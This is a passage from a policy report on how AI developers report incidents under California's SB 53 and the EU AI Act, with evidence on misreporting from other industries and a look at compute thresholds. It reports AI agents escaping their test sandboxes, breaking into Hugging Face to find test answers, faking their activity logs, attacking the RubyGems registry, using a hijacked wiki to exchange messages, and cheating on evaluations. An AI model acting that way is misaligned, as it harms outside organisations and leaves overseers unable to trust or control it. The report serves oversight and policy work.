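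Yet employers that broke a given rule were not significantly more likely to have missing claims than those that followed it. Incentives were a better predictor. A third of the under-reporting employers used injury figures to judge the performance of supervisors or the record-keeper, compared with 13 percent of those that reported every claim. People judged this way have a reason to leave injuries out.

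Other differences suggested that under-reporting was a mistake. Under-reporters more often ran several shifts (71 percent against 43 percent), so the record-keeper may never have heard about an injury at night. The survey's organisers had told seven employers to list only injuries from certain dates, and all seven left out claims from those dates.

These are simple comparisons in a small sample, and most under-reporters had missed only one claim. The study probably also understates deliberate omission, because more than half of the employers contacted did not take part, the interviewers worked for the state agency that runs the compensation scheme, and employers can be punished for breaking the record-keeping rules.

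Training may help record-keepers follow the rules. Lu, Rappin and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Record Keeper Training on Occupational Injury and Illness Reporting*, surveyed more than 400 record-keepers in the same state and found that those with formal training were more than five times as likely to follow the rules, after adjusting for workplace size and industry. But training was not randomly assigned, so careful employers may have been more likely both to provide it and to follow the rules. Training could also improve rule-following without making reports more complete, since Wuellner and Bonauto found little connection between following the rules and reporting every claim.

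### Where an honest answer is expensive

Chinese power plants provide a clearer test of motive, because new government limits gave some plants more reason than others to misreport their emissions. Until July 2014, coal plants could emit up to 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of gas. The limit then fell to 200 in most areas, but to 50 in "key regions", which were heavily polluted and densely populated. Monitors in the chimneys uploaded hourly readings to a public website in each province.

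*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these readings with NASA satellite data, which plant managers could not alter. It used 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres, so that emissions from other power stations would not obscure theirs.

| | Other regions | Key regions |
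|---|---|---|
| New limit (milligrams per cubic metre) | 200 | 50 |
| Fall according to the plants' monitors | 32.5 log points | 51 log points |
| Fall according to the satellite | 20.8 log points | None |

A log point is about 1 percent for small changes, but a fall of 51 log points is about 40 percent. The satellite also picks up pollution from other sources, so the two measures may not match exactly. Outside the key regions, they matched almost perfectly when the researchers included only plants with at least 70 percent of local capacity. In the key regions, plants reported the larger improvement, but the satellite detected none.

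Karplus and colleagues found no significant change in pollution from other factories nearby. They also found that monitors in key regions sometimes stopped recording for a few weeks, after which the plants reported much better compliance. They could not rule out that plants had moved production to boilers without monitors, in which case accurate readings would still understate the plants' total emissions. The comparison also rests on little data, since only 190 of the 901 monthly observations came from key regions, which would be seven or eight plants at the average number of observations per plant.

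Falsification was far from universal even there. After the deadline, the share of hours in which key-region plants reported meeting the limit fell from 100 percent to about 50 percent, and plants that felt free to invent figures would probably not have reported so many breaches. But the penalties for false data had historically been lower than the penalties for exceeding the limit, which gave managers the same kind of incentive as the Californian developer whose honest report would cost more than the fine for silence.

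American factories show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions in the Toxics Release Inventory with readings from the EPA's own air monitors, and found that large reported drops did not always coincide with drops in the monitors' readings. It also compared the first digits of the two sets of numbers. Under Benford's law, which holds for many sets of naturally varying numbers, the first digit *d* appears with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Where the monitors' readings followed a similar falling pattern, the factories' reports should have too, but the reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not.

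A digit test can detect poor figures but can't show why they are poor. A plant that writes "500 pounds" every year because nobody measured the release will produce too many fives, whether its manager is lazy or dishonest. Poor reporting may not be permanent. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied Benford's law to lead reports from before and after a change in regulation and found that they had become more accurate, which the researchers call a puzzle.

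### True readings from chosen days

Firms and governments can also mislead without reporting a false number. To save money, the EPA lets many American monitoring stations measure particle pollution on only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to study pollution around 1,193 of these stations on the other five days.

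The air was 1.6 percent dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the level of the annual legal standard, and it disappeared when recent air had been clean. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent cause. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day, and it also disappeared where stations closed.

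More frequent checking reduces this behaviour. Around stations that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zou suspects that local governments, which face the federal penalties, helped coordinate the behaviour. They were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which urges people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running.

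Some pollution monitors also seem to have stopped working just when high readings were likely. Mu, Rubin and Zou found in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that one in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 across the country and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The practice is therefore real but uncommon, and they could detect it only because local governments publish their alerts separately from the readings.

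A developer could do something similar with the internal-use summary it must give California, by running its assessments before a risky new model arrives and accurately reporting the results.

### The crash report that Cruise filed

The closest precedent for a false AI incident report comes from Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mainly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

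The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires firms to report such a crash within a day of learning of it, and its form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise did not mention the dragging in that report or in its 11 October update. It first reported the dragging on 3 November, ten days after California suspended its driverless permits.

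Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and it interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to the findings that Cruise published, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to show regulators the full video without explaining it, but connection problems probably kept them from seeing the crucial part. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them.

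According to the blogger Luu's notes on the law firm's report, a paralegal drafted the first of the two reports, and colleagues in the legal, communications and government affairs teams approved or edited it. They suggested replacing "launching" with "deflecting" in the description of the first impact, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. The employee who had set up the reporting system thought the dragging belonged in the report, but was on holiday.

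For the second report, the paralegal asked three colleagues whether there was any news, "in particular" about the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, meaning no news about her medical condition. The paralegal thought this meant there was no news at all and repeated the old account. Willimack and Nichols had found the same weakness in ordinary business surveys.

Other messages are harder to explain as confusion. After a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a company lawyer wrote that no regulator had "really clued in" that the car had moved again. Another employee thought the company was lucky that officials hadn't asked. When Cruise prepared its third report, one of its lawyers objected to including the dragging. But Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the first report, which makes deliberate concealment less likely.

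In November 2024 Cruise accepted a criminal charge and admitted that it had provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept such wording to avoid a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence than a verdict. It also doesn't flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, which dealt mainly with the spoken briefings, while the charge concerned the written report. Most probably, a few people preferred to leave out the dragging and many others never checked.

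Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them, all to add details about what its driving system had done. The October report had left out the same kind of detail. This is only a hint that the omissions were deliberate, though, because people who review a written account usually add to it.

The wording of NHTSA's form did not prevent the omission, but it made the omission hard to defend. One of Cruise's lawyers drafted an explanation that the report was meant only to notify the agency that a crash had occurred. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with a rule that explicitly requires post-crash details.

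| Consequence | Amount |
|---|---|
| NHTSA civil penalty | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 |
| California Public Utilities Commission penalty | $112,500 |

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) fined Cruise the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days in which it withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, and they probably hurt Cruise less than the other consequences did. Cruise lost its Californian licence, stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars, and its chief executive left (Fortune, 2024). SB 53 does not require AI developers to hold a licence that California could revoke, so a developer that files a similarly incomplete report has less to fear from the state.

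### What applies to a handful of well-advised firms

Of these findings, the Minnesota one applies least to frontier AI developers, because they are large, employ lawyers, and are few enough for an official to telephone each one. Ignorance of the law might still explain a missing report from a firm near the computing threshold, such as the one that kept no tally of its fine-tuning.

Big companies with good advice do leave out awkward facts. Romi, an accounting researcher, examined whether companies disclosed the environmental sanctions the EPA imposed on them from 1996 to 2006. The University of Arkansas's *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions* describes a high rate of non-compliance with the duty to disclose. Disclosure varied with the size of the penalty and with the arrival of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened corporate reporting. Some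 of the omissions therefore seem to have been deliberate, although a larger penalty is also harder to overlook.

The finding about performance reviews should apply to AI firms with little change. A developer that pays its safety managers partly according to how few incidents they record should expect them to record fewer. Similar communication failures should also occur at AI firms, perhaps especially at large ones. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew the fact that the person filing the second report needed.

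The findings of the Chinese and American pollution studies apply in principle to AI developers, who may also have the most reason to shade an answer when the truth would cross a legal line. The studies' methods are harder to apply, because satellites can't observe a developer's internal network. A digit test needs hundreds of numbers, but a few companies might file only a few dozen incident reports in total, mostly in prose. If only three firms give wrong answers, and honest errors are equally likely to go either way, all three will favour the firms one time in eight by chance.

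There is very little direct evidence about frontier developers. Outsiders cannot see the incident reports filed in California, so they cannot compare them with other evidence. The few known cases are ambiguous. OpenAI's staff may have hidden the incident that, according to LawAI, the company did not report to the European AI Office, or they may have sincerely judged that it did not qualify. Anthropic was slow to notice the false police tip, apparently because of weak monitoring, and it voluntarily disclosed the visa applications. Cruise's conduct could be judged because there was a public record of who knew what on which day, and none of these cases has one. The known cases also came to light partly because the companies talked about them, so they are weak evidence about incidents that companies kept quiet.

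Evidence from other industries suggests that most inaccuracies will probably be honest errors spread over every question, with a smaller amount of deliberate shading in the few answers that could lose the firm a contract or expose it to a lawsuit. Firms with lawyers will more often omit or carefully select facts than invent them, since a lawyer can defend an omission more easily. A regulator that accepts this estimate should improve the wording of the whole form and save its auditors for the answers that carry those risks. The estimate is a judgement that relies heavily on evidence from one car company and from industries with thousands of firms.

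An audit of developers' logs could help show whether false reports are mistakes or deliberate. Auditors would identify the events a firm should have reported, sort them into embarrassing and harmless ones, and count how many of each the firm left out. Staff remember serious events better than trivial ones, so an honest but disorganised firm should miss more of the harmless ones. If developers had left out 30 percent of the harmless events and 10 percent of the embarrassing ones, the state should spend its money on definitions and record-keeping. If the figures were reversed, better wording would do little, and the state should pay for more audits and raise the penalty for concealment.

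## Should judgement or observable events trigger an incident report?

Auditors can count the incidents a firm left out only if they can tell which events it had to report. That depends on the reporting trigger, the condition that requires a firm to file a report. Some triggers are observable events, such as a death, which an auditor can confirm from records. Others require a judgement, such as whether an event has made a catastrophe more likely, and honest experts may disagree. SB 53 uses both kinds, and the difference mattered when California had to decide how to treat an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

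### The Hugging Face break-in under California law

That month, OpenAI models under test for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, and a more capable, unreleased model. Nobody was injured. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it was still unclear that week whether the models had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

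The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require serious harm. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control of a frontier model, which the bill does not define. The catastrophe category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in fits one of the statute's listed causes, an unsupervised cyberattack by a model, but it did far less damage than this category requires.

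The deception category does not require an injury, but all five of its conditions must hold. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined most of these conditions before the end of July.

| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model is a frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations | Unknown for the unreleased model, whose training compute is not public |
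| It used deceptive techniques against its developer | Unclear in July; probably yes, since METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Probably |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Probably, since OpenAI was testing for hacking, not for escape or deception |
| This demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

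When a report is required only if all five conditions hold, it is easy to conclude that none is due. Suppose a lawyer thinks each condition is 80 percent likely to hold. If the conditions were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The conditions overlap, so the real figure would be somewhat higher, but an honest lawyer could still advise the company that it probably had nothing to report.

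Mission Local reported that on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state assembly hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". It did not report which condition Snow thought had failed. Since the other categories require injury or catastrophic damage, the Office must have ruled out the deception category as well, most likely because of its last condition, which Arnold and Llerena also thought was the hardest to satisfy. The financial harm was limited, and the event fell far short of the mass injury that legislators had in mind.

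Someone else could reasonably conclude the opposite. Arnold and Llerena describe the break-in as the first known cyber incident that unreleased AI systems carried out on their own, and learning that this can happen might well raise an expert's estimate of catastrophic risk. An auditor who later read the file could therefore not call either conclusion wrong. Arnold and Llerena add that officials often need the details of an incident to judge what it implies about risk, and a report is supposed to provide those details.

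The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and only in the deception category. Journalists have described the exclusion more broadly, with KQED reporting that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. If officials adopted the broader reading, a developer could treat anything that happened during a test as exempt, and several of the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

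### The same break-in under European rules

Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) concludes that only harm to property could plausibly apply, and even that is doubtful because "property" here appears to mean physical objects. California's SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data could count toward its $1 billion threshold but might not count under the EU Act.

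European legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, which are finished products such as software that screens job applicants. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but did not adapt the definition.

The Commission dealt with the problem in its guidelines, which also treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Its examples are cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights, including by the model itself. LawAI infers from this that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires a report if a company's model directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither document is binding, but the Commission is the only enforcer and has said it will follow its guidelines.

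The Act also applies only to models on the EU market, and it is unclear how far it covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in. LawAI argues that GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report then had to cover every model that played a significant part. Sol was released on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so even this argument depends on which date counts.

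OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. The European trigger was easier to meet than California's because it required no injury, but OpenAI still had to judge whether the breach was serious. By 21 July the attack was also public, so the company had little to lose by reporting it.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office sent both companies questions after judging the documents they had disclosed insufficient. The questions to Anthropic came after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

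### Why RubyGems went unreported

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the programming language Ruby, with hundreds of packages. According to LawAI, some of them tried to steal users' credentials. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry accepted no new users for four days from 12 May and that its staff had to delete over 500 malicious files. Outside researchers linked the attack to OpenAI on 11 September. A week later a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report about it (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

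OpenAI has given no public reason for reporting one incident and not the other. Euractiv suggests that the company reads "serious" narrowly, since the Hugging Face break-in seems to be the worst of its known incidents. OpenAI said its agents had carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information on RubyGems, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. A company that believed this could sincerely decide that no serious breach had occurred. A member of the RubyGems security team had called the same event "a major malicious attack" while it was happening.

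OpenAI may not have known at first that its agents had attacked RubyGems. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that the company either failed to find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face break-in, or found it and did not tell RubyGems. But OpenAI had confirmed its agents' involvement by 12 September, and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so ignorance cannot explain why the Commission still had no report on 18 September.

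The Act's scope may also have mattered. If the agents in May ran only on models that OpenAI had not released, its lawyers could have argued that the Act did not apply. This is a guess based on the timing, and OpenAI has not made the argument publicly.

Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming the filing. Eleven days after that confirmation, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. If Euractiv is right, the company reported only its worst incident, as a narrow reading would predict. If the spokesperson is right, OpenAI reported messages on an abandoned website but not an attack that closed a software registry to new users for four days, so severity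 cannot explain the choice.

The public knows even less about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

### Proposals for a new trigger

On 18 September Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told officials to recommend changes to the AI safety laws by 16 November. The changes were to include a new definition of critical safety incident that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

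LawAI responded with a list of events that developers would have to report whether or not anyone was harmed:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, the weights of an unreleased model
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

LawAI prefers observable events as triggers because a developer cannot be confident about judgements such as whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. It would also apply the reporting duty to every foundation model a frontier developer builds, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The state would then not need to know how much compute was used to train the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The Office of Emergency Services could add new categories by regulation.

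The list would clearly have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Its weak point is the word "controls", which developers could interpret differently. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. A developer could count each successful cheat as a circumvention of its controls and report thousands, or count none of them and report only escapes from a test environment.

LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and, as a catch-all, any other incident they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. It argues that the catch-all creates no legal uncertainty, since developers only have to act on what they believe. That is true for an honest developer, but to punish a dishonest one, the state would have to prove what its managers believed. The catch-all is therefore better seen as an invitation to report than as an enforceable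 duty.

Near misses raise a similar problem, because whether the Hugging Face break-in was one depends on which harm counts. It was a near miss under SB 53, where the relevant harm is injury or a billion-dollar loss. Under the federal guidance of October, it was a full control incident, because agents had compromised their operator's controls without instructions to do so. In its European analysis, LawAI would cover near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk, but identifying them requires the same kind of judgement that makes SB 53's deception category so hard to apply.

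A state could more easily start from records that developers already have reason to keep. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that near misses do not appear in the AI Act but appear three times in the Code of Practice. Signatories must take them into account when they identify risks, update a model's risk report or reassess their safety framework, but do not have to report each one. A state could ask developers how many near misses they have recorded without requiring a separate report on each.

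OpenAI, which had declined to support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, made its own proposal on 21 August. It asked California to extend the law to models in training or under evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI described such incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

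This wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it could miss a good deal of other misconduct by models. Anthropic's model submitted the 20 visa applications through a public form, and the State Department said the episode had not compromised its systems. The false tip to the Philadelphia police also went through a public form. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI would have to decide whether its agents' conduct "could" have exposed confidential information, which it and the outside researchers already disagree about.

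California has not yet changed the definition. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting among the recommendations the state published on 18 November, but gives no new wording for the trigger. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could prepare for new AI laws before they pass. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. A new Legislature takes office on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "full incident reporting", will probably decide whether to call a special session.

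Any change will need to include New York and Illinois as well as California. Arnold and Llerena note that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. If California alone switched to observable events, a developer would have to report an escape to California but not to the other two, and nobody could compare the states' incident counts.

### The case for a high threshold

California's Legislature chose the high threshold deliberately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that amendments limited some incident categories to events that actually cause harm, to meet opponents' concerns. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office exists to respond to emergencies, and software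 companies deal with minor security problems all the time.

The 80-odd losses of control in the state's complaint against OpenAI give a rough scale for the work a lower threshold would create. If five developers each reported 80 events a year, and each report took 10 hours to write and 2 hours to read, the developers would spend 4,000 hours in total, the work of a little over two full-time employees. The state would spend 800 hours, less than half of one official's year. Denmark's aviation authority receives about 3,700 reports a year, so 400 should not overwhelm a properly staffed office.

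Engineers would also have to write many of these reports while still dealing with the incident. Officials who had read 50 accounts of models retrying a blocked download might skim the one that mattered. Lawyers would object to every report, because the state might later use it in a lawsuit. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues that heavier monitoring duties would burden small developers more and protect established ones such as OpenAI.

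Most of these objections are about the effort each report takes, which a state can reduce. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a fuller report once the developer has resolved the incident, with periodic summaries for less urgent events. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recommend building infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, and warn that disclosures will be unreliable until there are standards for AI incidents. A two-level system would need a rule for sorting events between the levels. Applying that rule would take some judgement, but a misjudged event would at least still appear in a summary.

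### Three questions, tested on three events

SB 53's deception category shows how a legislature could replace judgement with facts. It combines three ideas: a model got round its developer's controls, it deceived the developer, and the event points to a greater risk of catastrophe. Engineers could answer a yes-or-no question about each from their logs and the written plan for the test:

1. Did the model use a network, computer or account that its settings or instructions ruled out?
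2. Did the model delete, alter or fake any record of its own actions?
3. Did the model submit or change anything on another organisation's system that its instructions did not name?

The question about other organisations' systems is a crude proxy for catastrophic risk, but an engineer can answer it without forecasting anything. The questions would apply to models in training, testing or internal use, and exclude anything the written plan told the model to attempt. The firm would have to report an event within 15 days if two or more answers were "yes", and include it in a quarterly list if only one was.

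| Event | Ruled-out network, computer or account | Faked or deleted record | Another organisation's system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Report within 15 days |
| RubyGems, May | Probably yes | Not known | Yes | Report within 15 days |
| Visa applications, May and August | Not known | Not known | Yes | Quarterly list, unless a second answer turns out to be yes |

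In the RubyGems case, the answer to the network question is based on OpenAI's statement that its agents used the registry to gain access to the internet, which suggests they otherwise had none. These questions would not have required OpenAI to decide whether the episode was serious. The visa case is less clear, because Hoefer does not report whether the model's instructions had ruled out the real form. Since nobody processed the applications, a line in a quarterly list seems about right.

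The exclusion for planned behaviour would matter in tests of escape. KQED describes one from April, in which a researcher at Anthropic asked an early Mythos model to escape from a closed system and send word. The model did so, then went further and reached the wider internet. The escape was planned, so it would not count as an incident, but reaching the wider internet would.

Developers could try to game the questions. A developer that told its agents to "use any website" could always answer no to the question about other organisations' systems. To prevent this, the form could treat a missing or unlimited list of approved sites as a yes. The worst result for an honest developer would be a longer quarterly list. A developer could also avoid a yes by not keeping logs, so the questions would need to be combined with something like LawAI's proposed duty to detect incidents.

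The questions were written with these three events in mind, so sorting them sensibly is only weak evidence that the questions work. A fairer test would have engineers from different companies separately answer the questions about incidents no drafter has seen, such as a sample from developers' own logs. If the engineers often disagreed, the questions would need more work.

### When discovery starts the clock

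SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, which the statute does not define. Anthropic took from July to late September to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the tip had qualified as a critical safety incident, the deadline would have depended heavily on what counts as discovery.

| The clock starts when | Report due |
|---|---|
| The model sends the tip | By mid-August, about six weeks before Anthropic knew of it |
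| An employee sees what the model did | In the first half of October |
| Lawyers conclude that the event qualifies | 15 days after they decide, whenever that is |

A company cannot meet a deadline that passes before it knows of the event. But if the deadline depends on its lawyers' conclusion, the company can delay the report by delaying the conclusion, especially when the trigger is as hard to apply as SB 53's deception category. New York's reasonable-belief test limits the delay, but the lawyers still have to form a belief about the same five conditions.

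Observable triggers make the middle option workable. Discovery would be the moment any employee first knew facts that made the required answers "yes". Auditors could usually date that moment from messages and alerts, without asking what anyone had concluded about catastrophic risk.

Starting the reporting clock earlier could also bring warnings in time to be useful. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If that activity included an agent on a forbidden network and a change to someone else's system, a 15-day deadline would have passed by 15 June at the latest, more than three weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. California would then have received a report of a weakness before the attack, rather than reading about the attack afterwards. It is not publicly known whether the May activity would have triggered a report.

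Slow detection is harder to deal with. Anthropic's model submitted visa applications in May and again in August, which suggests that the firm either missed the first batch or noticed it and didn't fix the problem. If OpenAI learned of the RubyGems attack only when outsiders published their findings, its 15 days would have begun four months after the event. A legislature could borrow the FAA's rule for pilots, whose 10 days run from when they knew or should have known of a mistake. But a developer that found an old incident in its logs might then already be late, which would give it a reason to keep quiet. It would be safer to give firms a full 15 days from the day an employee notices an incident, however old, and to penalise slow detection separately if the firm was not running the monitoring it had promised.

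SB 53's 15-day deadline covers only reports to the state, not notice to the affected organisation. When the researchers published their findings about RubyGems, they wrote that OpenAI had not told the registry who was behind the attack. A form could ask when the developer informed each affected organisation, so that officials could at least see such delays.

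## Can a compute figure keep its meaning as training changes?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover an incident only if it involves a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers usually estimate this total rather than count operations during training, and the estimate depends on choices that both statutes leave to them. The condition therefore involves judgment, even though its number makes it look more factual than the rest of the reporting trigger.

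### Two ways to estimate a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and *U* the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach on average.

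Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. At full speed for all 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips would perform 3.85 × 10^26 operations. In practice they spend much of their time waiting for data. The total reaches the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York at about 26 percent utilisation. At 35 percent the chips would perform 1.35 × 10^26 operations, and at 25 percent they would perform 0.96 × 10^26, which is just below the threshold.

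An invoice shows the chips and the hours, and a specification sheet gives the peak speed, but someone inside the firm has to supply the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed the chips actually reached. The term is easy to misread because many dashboards use "GPU utilisation" for the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, which might be 95 percent in a run that reaches a quarter of peak speed. A compliance officer who copied that figure would declare 3.7 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times the correct number.

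The architecture method estimates compute from the model's design. Processing each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more. With *P* parameters and *D* tokens, the total is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*. If the model in the example uses 400 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, the total is 0.96 × 10^26 operations, the same as the hardware estimate at 25 percent.

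The Commission offers this formula only for some models that use all their parameters on every token. Many large models have several times more parameters than they use on each token. If this one has 1.6 trillion in total and an engineer enters that number, the formula gives 3.84 × 10^26.

The estimates at 25 and 35 percent could both be accurate for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again, which can add up to a third to the work. If recomputation added the full third and the firm also had to repeat 5 percent of the work after crashes, chips running at 25 percent counting only useful work would be running at 0.25 × 4/3 × 1.05, or 35 percent, counting all of it. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out, but the American statutes do not mention it, so an honest firm could report a figure above or below the threshold.

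The compute count also depends on number format. An H100 chip calculates about twice as fast with coarse 8-bit numbers as with finer 16-bit ones. If the developer trained in 8-bit at 25 percent utilisation, its count would double to 1.9 × 10^26 with no more chips or days. The gap is 4.4-fold on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, according to Vladimir Nesov in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, and the American statutes refer only to "integer or floating-point operations". As developers move to coarser numbers, a given total will represent less work.

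Under the European guidelines, a provider's estimate must be accurate, in its own best judgement, to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 0.99 × 10^25 could have used up to 1.29 × 10^25, well over the European threshold. The provider must document its assumptions, so an official can at least see whether they all push the estimate in the same direction. SB 53 and the RAISE Act specify neither an estimation method nor a margin of error.

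### What goes into the total

Training now involves much more than one long run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour successful attempts. A separate reward model may score the attempts. Developers also generate synthetic training data, merge the parameters of several models, and use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The RAISE Act uses the same wording as SB 53 on which compute counts, according to the text reproduced by the insurance publisher IRMI.

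| Kind of computing | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including data the developer discards |
| Training another model that the developer merges in | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training the parent of a distilled model | Not mentioned | Need not count |
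| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Training reward models | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not mentioned | Need not count |

The American statutes also count "other material modifications" to an earlier model. A lawyer could argue that merging two models is one, but it's unclear from the phrase whether the second model's training belongs in the total. Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing used to generate all 100.

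The following invented model shows how much these rules matter. Its developer used the amounts in the last column, in units of 10^25 operations.

| Component | Narrow reading of SB 53 | Commission guidelines | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
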